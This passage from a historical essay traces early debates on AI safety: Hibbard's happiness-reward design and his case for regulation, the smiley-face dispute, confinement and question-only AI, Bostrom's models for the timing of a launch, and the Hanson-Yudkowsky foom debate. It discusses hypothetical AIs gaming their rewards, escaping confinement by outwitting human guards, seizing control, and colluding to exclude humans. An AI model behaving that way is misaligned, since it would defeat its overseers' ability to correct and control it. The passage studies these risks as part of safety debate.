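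Max More published a view opposed to Joy's in 2004. His Proactionary Principle grew out of an online summit that the Extropy Institute held that February in response to the US President's Council on Bioethics, which had been sceptical about using medicine to enhance people. More opposed the precautionary principle, which in its strong form requires people to hold back a new technology until its makers can show that it is safe. He thought the rule covered the harm a technology might do but left out the harm of going without it. He wanted anyone proposing a restriction to take into account the benefits that people would miss as a result.

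More allowed for restrictions proportionate to the likelihood and size of the harm, but it is unclear how AI would rank under his rules for prioritizing risks. He put immediate threats ahead of distant ones and more certain threats ahead of less certain ones, and in 2004 a hostile superintelligence was both distant and uncertain. He also gave priority to irreversible harms, which would include human extinction. He ranked risks to humans and other intelligent life above risks to other species, which could put an intelligent machine on the same level as a person.

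### Hibbard's design: machines that want people to be happy

Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thought that a ban would fail and that unregulated AI would almost certainly be unsafe. He proposed both a design for the machines and public control over the people who built them.

Hibbard published the design in a computer graphics journal in 2001. He thought that rules such as Asimov's Laws were hopelessly ambiguous, so he wanted to give machines safe motives instead. He relied on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a numerical reward. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build what those machines had learned permanently into more intelligent ones, which would be rewarded when people were happy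 and penalised when they were not. The more intelligent machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness and take it into account. In a passage that Yudkowsky later reproduced, Hibbard wrote that their primary emotion would be "unconditional love for all humans".

Some people thought the goal should be broader, such as altruism towards everyone and everything. Hibbard answered in May 2003 that programmers can state such a goal only in words. He argued that a machine can't understand the word "horse" until it has connected it with the sight, sound and smell of horses, and that it needs rewards to learn such connections. It therefore needs a goal before it can understand one stated in words. Recognising a smile, by contrast, required only technology that engineers already had or soon would.

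Hibbard also had a moral reason for putting humanity first. An AI that protected wider interests than human welfare might decide to destroy humanity because people are violent and xenophobic. He knew that some people thought this might be right, but wrote that he could not advocate any AI that might do it. Yudkowsky, by contrast, had given his allegiance in 1999 to whatever was objectively right. Hibbard still hoped that human values would improve. He expected the AI to learn that tolerant people are happier and to promote tolerance, which would give it considerable influence over the people it served.

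### Who would choose the machines' values

In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) objected that SIAI ignored politics. Yudkowsky had predicted in his 2001 book that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable", and had argued that the most advanced projects would attract the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to get safety right. Hibbard answered that wealthy organisations, not researchers, would make the decisions, since they would obtain the researchers' breakthroughs through publication, purchase or seizure. He expected the most powerful AIs to run on $5 billion computers rather than $5,000 desktops, and their owners to choose the goals, which would be profit for companies and political and military power for governments. He thought the dangerous AIs would be those that could form close personal relationships with huge numbers of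 people. He wanted a public movement to push elected governments into creating an agency that would monitor AI development and enforce safety rules.

Some SL4 members had no confidence in the public. Samantha Atkins wrote that most Americans believed in demons and could not find Iraq on a map, and told Hibbard, "Your faith in them is touching". This reminded Hibbard of Marxists he had argued with in the 1960s and 1970s, who claimed to serve humanity but despised ordinary people. Atkins's complaint bears on whether voters could judge an AI design, but Hibbard wanted expert inspectors to do that. Voters would decide whose interests the inspectors protected, and they don't need technical knowledge to have a claim to that decision.

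On 26 May Hibbard reduced the options to three.

| Policy | Who favoured it, according to Hibbard | His objection |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibit AI | Bill Joy | Technically impossible without halting progress worldwide, and unlikely because people would want the benefits |
| Allow it without regulation | SIAI and most SL4 members | Politically impossible once voters took fright, and almost certainly unsafe |
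| Allow it and regulate it | Hibbard | No guarantee of safety, but better than the alternatives |

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher on the list, thought the argument was about speed. Regulators could respond to a "soft takeoff", in which AI improves gradually, but not to a "hard takeoff", in which one system suddenly improves itself beyond everyone's reach. Hibbard expected the first intelligent machines to be decades away, and the Singularity to follow years or decades later, because even a very intelligent mind needs long experience to acquire good judgement. He thought this would give voters time to notice and react. He opposed regulating research in 2003 because nothing yet came close to real intelligence, but he accepted that regulation would come too late if the Singularity happened quickly. By this time he and Yudkowsky both wanted a superintelligence that served all of humanity, so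 their disagreement over regulation depended less on values than on how fast they expected AI to develop and how far they trusted governments.

Hibbard also answered the objection that rules would slow honest projects and let outlaws win. An outlaw project would have to hide its computers and staff, while honest ones could receive public money. He cited a US federal budget of about $2.3 trillion and worldwide spending on information technology of $3 trillion a year, and could imagine a government project for safe AI on that scale. He found countries without regulation "a disturbing problem", but hoped that democracies would cooperate and that other kinds of government would keep disappearing. That hope has not held up well, since the spread of democracy stalled soon afterwards and China became a major developer of AI.

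Hibbard put the probability of unsafe AI without regulation close to 1.0, a figure he judged rather than calculated. Much of his case depends on it. Even clumsy rules are worth trying if unregulated AI is nearly sure to end badly, but if it has a fair chance of ending well, rules that handicap the most careful builders could make things worse.

Yudkowsky responded by asking for one rule, specific enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity. He said that no previous supporter of regulation had been able to name one. Hibbard replied that his argument rested on the danger of having no regulation, and that he did not claim to have all the answers. He then wrote a draft regulation for SIAI. Yudkowsky's challenge was fair, because a regulator would have to know what a safe design looks like, and nobody did. That was an equally strong objection to SIAI's own proposal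 to build one.

In December 2005 Hibbard added that SIAI was unlikely to finish first against competitors such as Google, IBM, Microsoft and the US Department of Defense. Even if it did, he thought, the government would take over the project. He cited George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee whom the government forbade to publicise an encryption device he tried to patent in 1977. But Hibbard admitted that the government later more or less gave up trying to suppress research on encryption, which suggests that such control may not last. His other objection is harder to answer: Yudkowsky's 2004 design was meant to stop safely if humanity's wishes proved too chaotic to combine, but that would not prevent somebody else from building a superintelligence without such scruples.

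### The 2006 dispute over smiling faces

In June 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter that quoted Hibbard's 2001 article as an example of a disastrous mistake. He asked whether a superintelligence with a built-in reward for human smiles would fill the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". A machine that counted such pictures as happy people would need very little material to make them. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so if each picture took a million atoms, one gram would make 50 million billion of them, several million for each person alive.

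Hibbard found this absurd. He argued that any machine capable of this would recognise human expressions better than people can and would not be fooled by a drawing. Yudkowsky replied on 6 June that the machine would seem foolish only to someone who had the programmers' wishes in mind. "The AI *is* the code", he wrote, so it would not inspect its code and hand it back if the programmers had made a mistake.

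In a later message, Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could easily tell a smiling person from a drawing, but said the question was whether it would put them in the same category. He imagined trainers showing a young AI fifteen examples, with three human smiles marked as good and twelve other things (dogs, cats, boats and cars) marked as bad. Two rules fit these examples perfectly: "smiling humans are good" and "anything shaped like a smile is good". Later the AI sees eighteen new things, including two human smiles and three drawings of smiles. The two rules give different answers for the drawings, and nothing in the new data settles which rule the trainers meant. A more powerful computer doesn't help, because it can apply either rule without error.

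The trainers would also discover the problem too late. A young AI can't fill a galaxy with pictures of smiles, so nobody could mark that outcome as bad beforehand. Once the AI could do it, the artificial smiles would far outweigh the trainers' frowns.

Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with a story, possibly a legend, about the US Army training a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones instead, because the tank pictures had been taken on cloudy days. Hibbard complained that he had never proposed using a network like that. He pointed out that reinforcement learning is a type of problem that many methods can solve. He counted evolution as an example, since survival rewards some mutations and not others. The failure of a primitive network therefore did not show that every method would fail.

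Hibbard had also changed the design and no longer wanted to build in a fixed idea of happiness. In a 2004 paper he had proposed two learning processes that run side by side. The first would keep learning to recognise humans and their happiness, and would be rewarded when people agreed with it. The second would learn how to act, and its reward would be the happiness that the first process recognised. He reasoned that people broadly agree on what a human is, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn this consensus if it was rewarded for agreeing with them.

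Yudkowsky thought the same problem would recur if human agreement were the reward, because the machine might fill the galaxy with tiny speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" He had the better argument here. Hibbard showed that a machine could learn what people mean by happiness, but it could still pursue whatever its reward actually measures unless its builders also managed to make it act on what people mean.

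Hibbard was right that Yudkowsky had not proved his general claim. A system that keeps learning from people is also better than one that never changes its first idea of happiness, because it leaves some room for correction. Yudkowsky had no working alternative either. He said he couldn't think offhand of any positive proposal in his 2001 book that he would still call correct, except perhaps a standard piece of mathematics.

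Hibbard tried to block the other bad incentives one at a time. The machine would score a dead person as maximally unhappy, so that it would not kill miserable people. It would average happiness across people, so that it would gain nothing by increasing their number. Averaging also removes the reward for making ever more pictures, but a machine could still mistake pictures for people, and a vast number of perfect smiles would then bring its average close to the maximum.

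Robin Lee Powell, another SL4 member, objected that even a machine that recognised real people correctly might switch their pleasure centres permanently on. Hibbard answered that it would aim for long-term satisfaction with life, which most people associate with love, meaningful work and good conversation, not constant pleasure. Powell replied that he would leave people's brains alone because he cared about what they said they wanted, whereas Hibbard's machine would act only on what made them happy. Hibbard thought that what people say is part of how they express their happiness. But people can knowingly refuse something that would make them happier, and Powell wanted that refusal to count. Making the machine better at recognising happiness would not settle this disagreement, which was about what the machine should aim for.

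At first neither man persuaded the other. According to *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, Hibbard's annotated list of his writings, he published a paper in May 2012 on machines that deceive themselves to obtain a reward. He proposed defining the machine's goal in terms of its model of the world, so that it would place little value on the results of fooling itself. That September he wrote a note entitled "The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column". In December SIAI awarded him a prize for a safety paper, and he became a research associate there. He had moved towards Yudkowsky on the technical question but not on the political one. In 2016 he wrote that he had long considered the social and political dangers of AI more serious than the technical ones.

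### Wei Dai's alternative for SIAI

Wei Dai, one of the digital money pioneers from the Extropians list, thought that SIAI had the wrong priorities. In "SIAI's direction", an SL4 message that the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* dates to 23 October 2004, he suggested that it might "do more good" by putting more resources into publicising the dangers of unsafe AI. He also wanted it to explore other routes to the Singularity, for example by studying human cognition and planning for intelligence amplification, so that people would know what to do when the technology became available.

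SIAI was already doing a little of this. Five months earlier, Emerson (2004) had promoted a campaign called "3 Laws Unsafe", about the failings of Asimov's Laws, in the institute's bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, and had mentioned brain enhancement as another route to superhuman intelligence. But Dai was proposing these as alternatives to building an AI. Warnings and preparation would still be of some use if Friendly AI proved too hard, whereas a flawed attempt to build a Friendly AI could kill everyone. Publicity is also dangerous, because people who hear that AI could become immensely powerful may decide to build it.

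Den Otter had also wanted enhancement before AI, but he wanted it for himself. Dai asked which policy would do the most good, and his proposal didn't require him to be among the people enhanced. In 2011 he explained that he had in mind using cloning or embryo selection to produce many more people as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, and having the world try to delay AI until they had grown up and could work on making it friendly.

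That plan would have been useless to den Otter, who was already an adult. In April 1999 Yudkowsky had dismissed intelligence amplification because it "takes too damn long" and has to begin in infancy to make much difference. Someone in Dai's position could weigh a wait of twenty or thirty years against a better chance for humanity. But den Otter wanted to become superintelligent himself, and amplification came too late for him, so he depended on uploading.

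Dai and den Otter would also have reacted differently to a proof that an AI was safe. Dai's enhanced researchers were supposed to build a Friendly AI eventually, so a convincing proof would have removed most of the reason to wait for them. The same proof would not have satisfied den Otter, who expected a second-rate life under even a benevolent AI and saw no use for peers.

*AI Risk and Opportunity*, a later series of posts on LessWrong, quotes Dai's version of the general question, "In what direction should we nudge the future". Its list of possible answers includes intelligence amplification and raising awareness, the two that Dai had urged on SIAI. Neither is enough by itself. More intelligent people might speed up dangerous AI as much as safe AI, so Dai's plan also needed someone to hold AI back in the meantime. He gave no sign in 2011 of knowing who could do that, but he still considered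 SIAI's plan a mistake when he returned to the subject in 2025.

### Confining an AI or only asking it questions

Others hoped to benefit from a superintelligence without giving it any power. The usual proposal was to run it on isolated hardware and let it communicate only with its operators until they were satisfied that it was safe. In another version, the machine would only answer questions, and people would decide what to do with the answers.

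Vernor Vinge reported in 1993 that Eric Drexler agreed superhuman machines were coming and could be dangerous, but thought people could confine them, examine their results and use those results safely. Confinement also appealed to newcomers on SL4, who saw no reason to trust a machine before testing it.

Both versions would give people more authority than Friendly AI did. The operators of a confined AI would decide what it could learn, whom it could talk to and whether to release it. The users of a question-answering machine would choose the questions and could ignore the answers. Under Yudkowsky's 2004 design for Friendly AI, the programmers could stop the AI but not steer it. Confinement also seemed to postpone the hardest problem, because nobody would have to define what humanity wants before switching the machine on.

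Vinge did not think that people could keep such authority. He wrote in his 1993 essay that a machine far more intelligent than people would not be humankind's "tool", any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. Yudkowsky had a more basic objection. In his 2001 book he criticised what he called the adversarial attitude, in which programmers assume that the AI will want to harm them and look for ways to restrain it. He thought they should build a mind that did not want to harm anyone, because restraints would require people to outwit something more intelligent than themselves. In 2002 he ran a few role-playing exercises on SL4 and concluded that a human guard was an inadequate safeguard, though a handful of volunteers is thin evidence about real operators. His objection is to relying on confinement alone, so a project that had done its best to build a friendly machine would still have reason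 to test it in isolation.

Even if the machine could only answer questions, its most valuable answers would be those that people could not have worked out, and these are often the hardest to check. If people followed such answers without understanding them, they would keep formal authority, but the machine would be making many of the decisions. Refusing to act on anything they couldn't check would be safer, but they would lose much of the benefit, and a less cautious rival might overtake them.

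Confinement also does nothing about AIs that other people build, so its supporters needed something like Hibbard's inspectors to make everyone adopt it. They needed an answer to his worry about ownership too, because a company or army that owned a perfectly obedient question-answering machine would choose the questions and could keep the answers to itself.

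## How long to wait when waiting costs lives

Hibbard's inspectors and Dai's enhanced researchers would both have needed years, and by Yudkowsky's count 150,000 people were dying every day. Anyone who hoped a superintelligence would end most of those deaths had to weigh them against the danger of building one too early. Nick Bostrom did this in a philosophy paper in 2003 and again, with explicit formulas, in 2026. He had corresponded with transhumanists in the 1990s (Ough, 2025) and by 2003 was a postdoctoral fellow at Oxford.

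### Future lives and present ones

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many people will never live because humanity is slow to settle space. Bostrom took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, to contain 10¹³ stars. Machines built around one star might perform 10⁴² operations per second, and simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷. The supercluster could therefore support 10³⁸ simulated people at a time. If each lives for a century, a century's delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or about 3 × 10²⁸ per second, which Bostrom rounded up to 10²⁹. He then repeated the calculation with ten billion biological humans for each star and still got more than 10¹³ lives per second.

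Bostrom concluded from these numbers that anyone who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible should put reducing the risk of extinction ahead of speed, because extinction loses all of a very long future and a delay loses only a few years of it. Galaxies last for billions of years, and one percent of a billion years is ten million years. He therefore judged that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point was worth more than ten million years of delay. The number of lives per second doesn't affect this result, because it multiplies both sides of the comparison.

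The calculation assumes that a civilisation will survive the wait. If each year carried a 0.01 percent chance of another fatal catastrophe, a century of waiting would cancel the percentage point gained by waiting. Later writers mostly kept Bostrom's point about extinction. According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, they typically use "astronomical waste" to mean the cost of failing to settle space, although Bostrom coined the phrase for the cost of delay.

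Bostrom reached a different answer for people who hold a "person-affecting" view, on which we owe nothing to people who might never exist. On this view, if no one now alive would live to see space settled, extinction would take about 40 years from each of six billion people, a disaster he put in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease. But he thought it overconfident to give less than a 1 percent chance that a Singularity or a cure for ageing would arrive in time for some of them. Those people might then live for billions of subjective years, which they would lose if humanity went extinct or if they died of old age first. Someone who counts only existing people therefore has to balance speed against safety, whereas someone who counts all future lives should choose safety whenever the two conflict.

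### The dragon and the missile

Bostrom made the case against delay in a story, *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (2002), which the *Journal of Medical Ethics* published in 2005. A dragon demands 10,000 people every evening, and over the centuries the number grows to 100,000. People get used to it. The king builds a railway to deliver the victims, and his adviser on morality says that being eaten fulfils human nature. When engineers find a material that can pierce the dragon's scales and ask for money to build a missile, the king is busy hunting a tiger. The missile eventually kills the dragon, and the king asks why they hadn't started five or ten years sooner.

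The dragon stands for ageing. Bostrom estimated that about 70 people would die for each minute of delay, and wrote that if a cure came in 25 years instead of 24, more people would die in the extra year than live in Canada. The arithmetic is right, since 70 deaths a minute is about 37 million a year and Canada had about 32 million people at the time.

The king is more cautious about launching the missile than about starting the project. A week before the planned date, the scientist in charge tells him that it is ready. Launching immediately would save 700,000 people, but a miss would set the project back about four years. He thinks for almost an hour, then sends her away to check everything again. The dragon would kill about 146 million people in four years, so the extra week saves lives on average if the checks lower the chance of a miss by more than half a percentage point. The king could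 build a second missile after a miss, but a failed superintelligence might leave nobody to try again, which would justify much longer checks.

### A rule for when to stop waiting

The same reasoning gives a general rule for AI. The model that follows is only an illustration, with made-up numbers. It uses four quantities:

- *p* is the chance that AI goes badly if people launch it now.
- *r* is the yearly fall in that chance while they go on working.
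- *m* is the yearly chance of losing the prize by waiting, for example by dying first.
- *v* is the worth of the bad outcome, from 0 (worthless) to 1 (as good as success).

Success counts as 1. A launch at time *t* then has an expected worth of [1 − *p*(*t*)] + *v* × *p*(*t*), or 1 − (1 − *v*)*p*(*t*). The chance that the prize is still available by then is e^(−*mt*), so a plan to launch at time *t* is worth

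V(*t*) = e^(−*mt*)[1 − (1 − *v*)*p*(*t*)].

Waiting pays as long as V is rising. Since *r* is the rate at which *p* falls, differentiating gives

dV/d*t* = e^(−*mt*){(1 − *v*)*r* − *m*[1 − (1 − *v*)*p*]}.

The exponential is always positive, so waiting pays while

(1 − *v*)*r* > *m*[1 − (1 − *v*)*p*].

The left side is how much a year of safety work adds to the value of a launch, and the right side is how much a year of waiting subtracts from it. The table applies the rule to three people who all put the present risk at 20 percent. The last column assumes the risk shrinks by a tenth every year, from 20 percent to 18, then 16.2. Each person launches when the two sides become equal.

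| What the person counts | *m* | *v* | Waiting pays if risk falls each year by more than | Best wait if risk shrinks by a tenth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only their own survival | 1% | 0 | 0.8 percentage points | 8 years |
| Humanity's long future | 0.01% | 0 | 0.008 percentage points | 51 years |
| Humanity's long future, and an AI successor almost as much | 0.01% | 0.9 | 0.1 percentage points | 29 years |

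These people agree on how dangerous AI is and how fast the danger is falling, yet their best launch dates are up to 43 years apart. Dai's plan might have taken thirty years. For someone who values humanity's long-term future, waiting that long loses about 0.3 percent of that future's value, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by even a quarter of a percentage point. Someone who cares only about their own survival has a 74 percent chance of living through those thirty years, so they would do better to launch now at 80 percent odds, even if waiting would remove the danger altogether.

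A high opinion of AI successors, which several writers defended in the 2020s, also shortens the wait, but less than one might expect. The third person would have to consider the bad outcome nearly 99 percent as good as success to be in as much of a hurry as the person who fears dying, and at 100 percent they would have no reason to wait.

How long people are willing to wait also depends on the dangers they expect. The figure of 0.01 percent a year assumes that humanity is fairly safe without AI. Someone who expected a nanotechnology war, as Yudkowsky did in 1999, would use a far higher *m*. At 1 percent a year, someone devoted to humanity's long future would follow the same rule as someone who cared only about their own life. A preference for speed is therefore poor evidence of selfishness unless we also know what the person expected to happen during the wait.

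In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found it surprisingly easy to get results in which a risk of a few percent is a rational gamble for humanity. Binder added that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger risks, so spreading safety techniques may not always make the world safer. A technique that lowers the risk can also make these actors willing to launch.

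The illustration gives no value to the years that people live while they wait. It treats the risk as a known number, although a project would learn more about it by testing its machine. It covers only one step ahead, so it would leave out a breakthrough expected in five years. It also assumes that nobody else can launch in the meantime, but a cautious project gains less by waiting if a careless rival might launch first. It places all the danger at the launch, whereas *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) includes hazards from what a laboratory has already built, which remain during a pause. That paper also allows for growth in computing power, which would let the laboratory move faster when it resumed.

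Some outcomes could be worse than death, which would make *v* negative. If the bad outcome is as bad as success is good (*v* = −1), even someone who counts only their own life should wait if waiting brings an improvement of just 0.3 percentage points a year.

### Cryonics as a reason for patience

Cryonics lowers *m* for people who want to be there themselves. If preservation and revival have a chance *c* of working, someone who dies during the wait loses the prize only with probability 1 − *c*, and *m* falls to about *m*(1 − *c*). Suppose the first person in the table signs up and thinks the chance is 50 percent. Their *m* halves to 0.5 percent, the improvement they need falls from 0.8 to 0.4 percentage points a year, and their best wait grows from 8 years to 14. If they put the chance at 10 percent instead, their best wait grows by only about a year.

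A frozen customer still needs the AI launch to go well, since a hostile AI would have no reason to revive anyone. Cryonics therefore makes the launch date matter less, but the risk matters just as much. The cryonics company also has to keep its customers frozen the whole time, and any yearly chance that it fails reduces the benefit.

### Bostrom's 2026 model

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) worked out in detail the argument about people now alive that his 2003 paper had sketched. He left future generations to another paper and set aside what he called "arcane" considerations, including the moral status of digital minds. He thought developing superintelligence was more like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and he objected to comparing it with Russian roulette.

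His first model offers only two options, to launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. With it, he supposed, everyone could permanently have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everybody, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true when *x* is below 97 percent. That limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

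His second model allows waiting. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before a launch (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). The expected number of years left is

E(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*)[1 − *p*(*t*)]/*m*₁.

The first term counts the years before the launch. The second counts the years after it, provided the person lives to see it and it goes well. Bostrom let the risk shrink by a fixed percentage each year and found the launch date that makes E as large as possible. A selection of his results:

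| Yearly reduction in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

When safety improves very slowly, waiting achieves too little to be worth the deaths. When it improves very fast, a short wait is enough. Long waits make sense only when safety improves at an intermediate rate and the initial risk is high.

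With a 20 percent risk that shrinks by a tenth a year, the best wait is 8 months in Bostrom's model and 8 years in the illustration above. Most of the gap comes from the death rate, which Bostrom set at 2.5 percent a year instead of 1 percent. His figure is an average for everyone alive, so it treats a child and a 90-year-old as equally likely to die next year. He acknowledged that the best date differs from person to person. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should prefer an earlier launch. Giving priority to the worst off also favors launching earlier.

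Bostrom then added complications that lengthened or shortened the best wait for this case. Valuing each future year 3 percent less than the one before lengthens the wait from 8 months to 2.6 years, because the distant centuries that success would bring then count for less. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now, the best choice is to launch at once. Most people value an extra decade less when they already expect to live for centuries, and once he allowed for this, the wait came to 1.1 years.

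In a further model he separated the time before anyone can build a superintelligence from a deliberate pause afterwards. He expected safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study it directly and get its help. In one typical scenario, the risk fell at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few months, 25 percent for the next year, and much more slowly after that. With an initial risk of 20 percent, the best pause was between zero and 1.3 years in all eight of his scenarios. He also found that people should often speed up the earlier stage if they could. He summarised this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The king in his fable learned a similar lesson about the missile.

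Bostrom wrote that his analysis did not by itself support any particular policy. He warned that a pause might come too early, drive the work into secret military programmes, or become a permanent ban. He was most comfortable with a leading developer using its lead to pause for safety work, since such a pause would end when a competitor caught up, but he thought the leaders were only a few months ahead.

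### Objections to the 2026 paper

That disclaimer did not satisfy Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician who counts Bostrom among his main influences. In *Full speed ahead!*, he argued that it would let Bostrom disown a reckless recommendation while readers acted on it. He had some reason to worry, because Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic with influence over how fast AI develops, gave a summary of Bostrom's paper the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it" (*Import AI 445*, 2026).

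Haggstrom also complained that Bostrom counted people's well-being and ignored most of what they want, including what they want for future generations. He thought nobody should build a superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, which Bostrom had not mentioned. Haggstrom is 58, so he is more likely than most people to die in the next few years, which in Bostrom's model is a reason for haste. He is not persuaded, because he thinks AI may kill him before he is 65 and because he cares about people who don't exist yet.

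Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point about preferences in the LessWrong comments on Bostrom's paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Kulveit wrote that ordinary people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that a count of healthy life-years misses this. Bostrom had argued that concern for family roughly cancels out, because the old want their grandchildren to be safe while the young want their grandparents to be saved. That may be true of families alive today, but it doesn't account for a wish for humanity to continue. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it might deserve a voice in a "moral parliament" of competing views, so the paper is weak evidence about what he himself wants.

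Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was harsher, comparing the paper's moral stance to that of someone who doesn't want to die and doesn't mind killing others to avoid it. This comparison is unfair to a view that gives equal weight to eight billion strangers. His stronger argument is that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that voters and governments give little weight to people who might exist in future millennia, and that it can be useful to work out what follows from various theoretical positions.

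Another commenter noticed a footnote in which Bostrom said the risk could also be read as the share of humanity that dies. Read that way, a launch that is certain to kill 97 percent of people gets the same score in the first model as one with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone, and most people would find the first launch appalling. Bostrom answered that the model was only about life expectancy and was not meant to show that such a risk is acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery might differ morally from letting a technology go ahead.

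Several readers asked why the only choices were superintelligence or death at 80. A commenter called quetzal_rainbow argued that cryonics offers similar hope without the risk of killing everyone. Bostrom accepted that progress in cryonics, or better still in anti-ageing medicine, would make it best for people now alive to wait longer. He thought existing preservation methods had a decent chance of being good enough, but observed that hardly anyone uses them. In one example in his paper, people learn that age-related decline will slow by 90 percent within five years. Waiting 50 years for a safe AI would then add no more to their risk of death than waiting ten years does now. He did not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, so in his main tables he in effect assumes it will not happen.

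The most revealing criticism came from a reader who kept Bostrom's model but changed one assumption, supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With an initial risk of 20 percent that shrinks by a tenth a year, the best wait rises from 8 months to 11 years. People would still expect to live for about 1,000 years, and by Bostrom's formula the risk at launch would fall from about 19 percent to 6 percent. While reprogramming the model, the reader also found an error in one cell of the main table, which lists a wait of 14.3 years that should be about 31.

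## From arguments to organisations, 2008 to 2017

Bostrom's models treat superintelligence as something that one decision-maker launches on a chosen date. In November and December 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on Overcoming Bias about whether such a moment would come. They called it "foom", slang for an AI suddenly improving itself beyond everyone's reach. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. By 2017, people who had followed such arguments were running or funding laboratories that meant to build superintelligent machines.

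### One machine or many

Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool. It would improve its own tools in private, use the better tools to improve them again, and emerge so productive that it could dominate most industries. He thought the closest real case was Douglas Engelbart's. Engelbart understood in 1962 that computers could speed up the work of improving computers. His team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding a few years later and never came to dominate any industry. Hanson thought this was because good tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community, and he expected the same of AI.

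Hanson estimated that an AI that went from unimportant to ruling the world within a week would have to grow in ability by more than twenty powers of ten, doubling about every two and a half hours. Yudkowsky rejected the figure. He expected some years of slower growth up to a critical point, then a hundredfold to millionfold improvement before the AI acquired nanotechnology. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), a list of his positions, he added that a rise lasting two years would support his argument as well as one lasting a week. He expected the rise because an AI could redesign its own mind, and because human minds have so many visible flaws that much better ones must be possible. Hanson answered that noticing a flaw, such as a car's bumper being too heavy, doesn't teach anyone how to make a car.

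Yudkowsky illustrated the choice facing the first such AI with invented payoffs of 10 for sharing technology and trading with people, and 1,000 for taking over the universe. If he was right, the AI would take over unless its builders had already given it the right values. On this view, the only thing worth doing was to be the first to get those values right.

Hanson thought this kind of talk could cause the conflict it described. He argued that any big technology looks like a war once each side believes the other is fighting one, and he wanted firms to develop AI as they develop other products, within "systems of peace and property". Yudkowsky replied that beliefs make that much difference only in an intermediate case, where a leader pulls ahead if rivals hoard their discoveries but not if they share them. He thought nanotechnology was probably like that, but that with AI, even a project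 that had shared everything could make one more discovery that let it take over.

### Law or values

Hanson set out his alternative most fully in October 2009, in a post called "Prefer Law to Values". He had asked his undergraduates what sort of robots they would like, and most wanted them short, stupid, short-lived and easily killed. A workshop of experts after that year's Singularity Summit was more generous but agreed that future robots must have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed the point. He argued that people choosing a country to move to look for a place where they can earn a living and needn't fear robbery, rather than checking how its inhabitants answered a survey of values. They should likewise want robots to be capable partners who keep the law. Later, when robots could do everything better than people, humans would be like retired immigrants, living on their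 savings and needing only that the robots respect property. If the robots used the same law to keep the peace among themselves, they would have a reason not to break it.

This strategy suits somebody who expects many AIs, none of them dominant, and enough time for institutions to adapt. Its weak point is the last step. Yudkowsky feared a rapid takeoff even if many AIs shared in it, because they "would have no trouble coordinating" to cut humans out of their legal system. Hanson expected future societies to cancel some old property rights. He doubted that they would honour a system that gave most of the world's income to a few "ancients", his word for people from our time who lived on as uploads, but he thought they would honour smaller claims, to land or sunlight, to keep the peace. Yudkowsky asked him to explain how a poor majority of AIs would throw out the large claims, and Hanson said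 he would consider writing about it. But a majority able to cancel the large claims could probably cancel the small ones too. Max More had run into the same problem in 1999, when he couldn't tell den Otter what humans would offer a much stronger trading partner.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much a change of values would matter. Hanson expected values to keep changing through competition, as they always had. His example was people living as software who would be only mildly upset by death, since many recent copies of them would survive. He could see why they would feel that way, "and it doesn't seem a terrible thing to me". Yudkowsky asked what good thing Hanson's future contained if almost nobody in it valued that thing for its own sake. Hanson replied that he was describing the world as it is, not as he wanted it to be.

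Yudkowsky gave his own answer a few weeks later in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He argued that a future which doesn't inherit human morals in detail will contain almost nothing of worth, and he tried to show this by imagining minds that each lacked one human value. A mind with every human value except boredom might find a single excellent experience and replay it forever. A mind that cared about the feeling of discovery, but not about discovering anything, would produce only the feeling. A mind that cared about everything except conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though he wasn't sure such a mind was possible.

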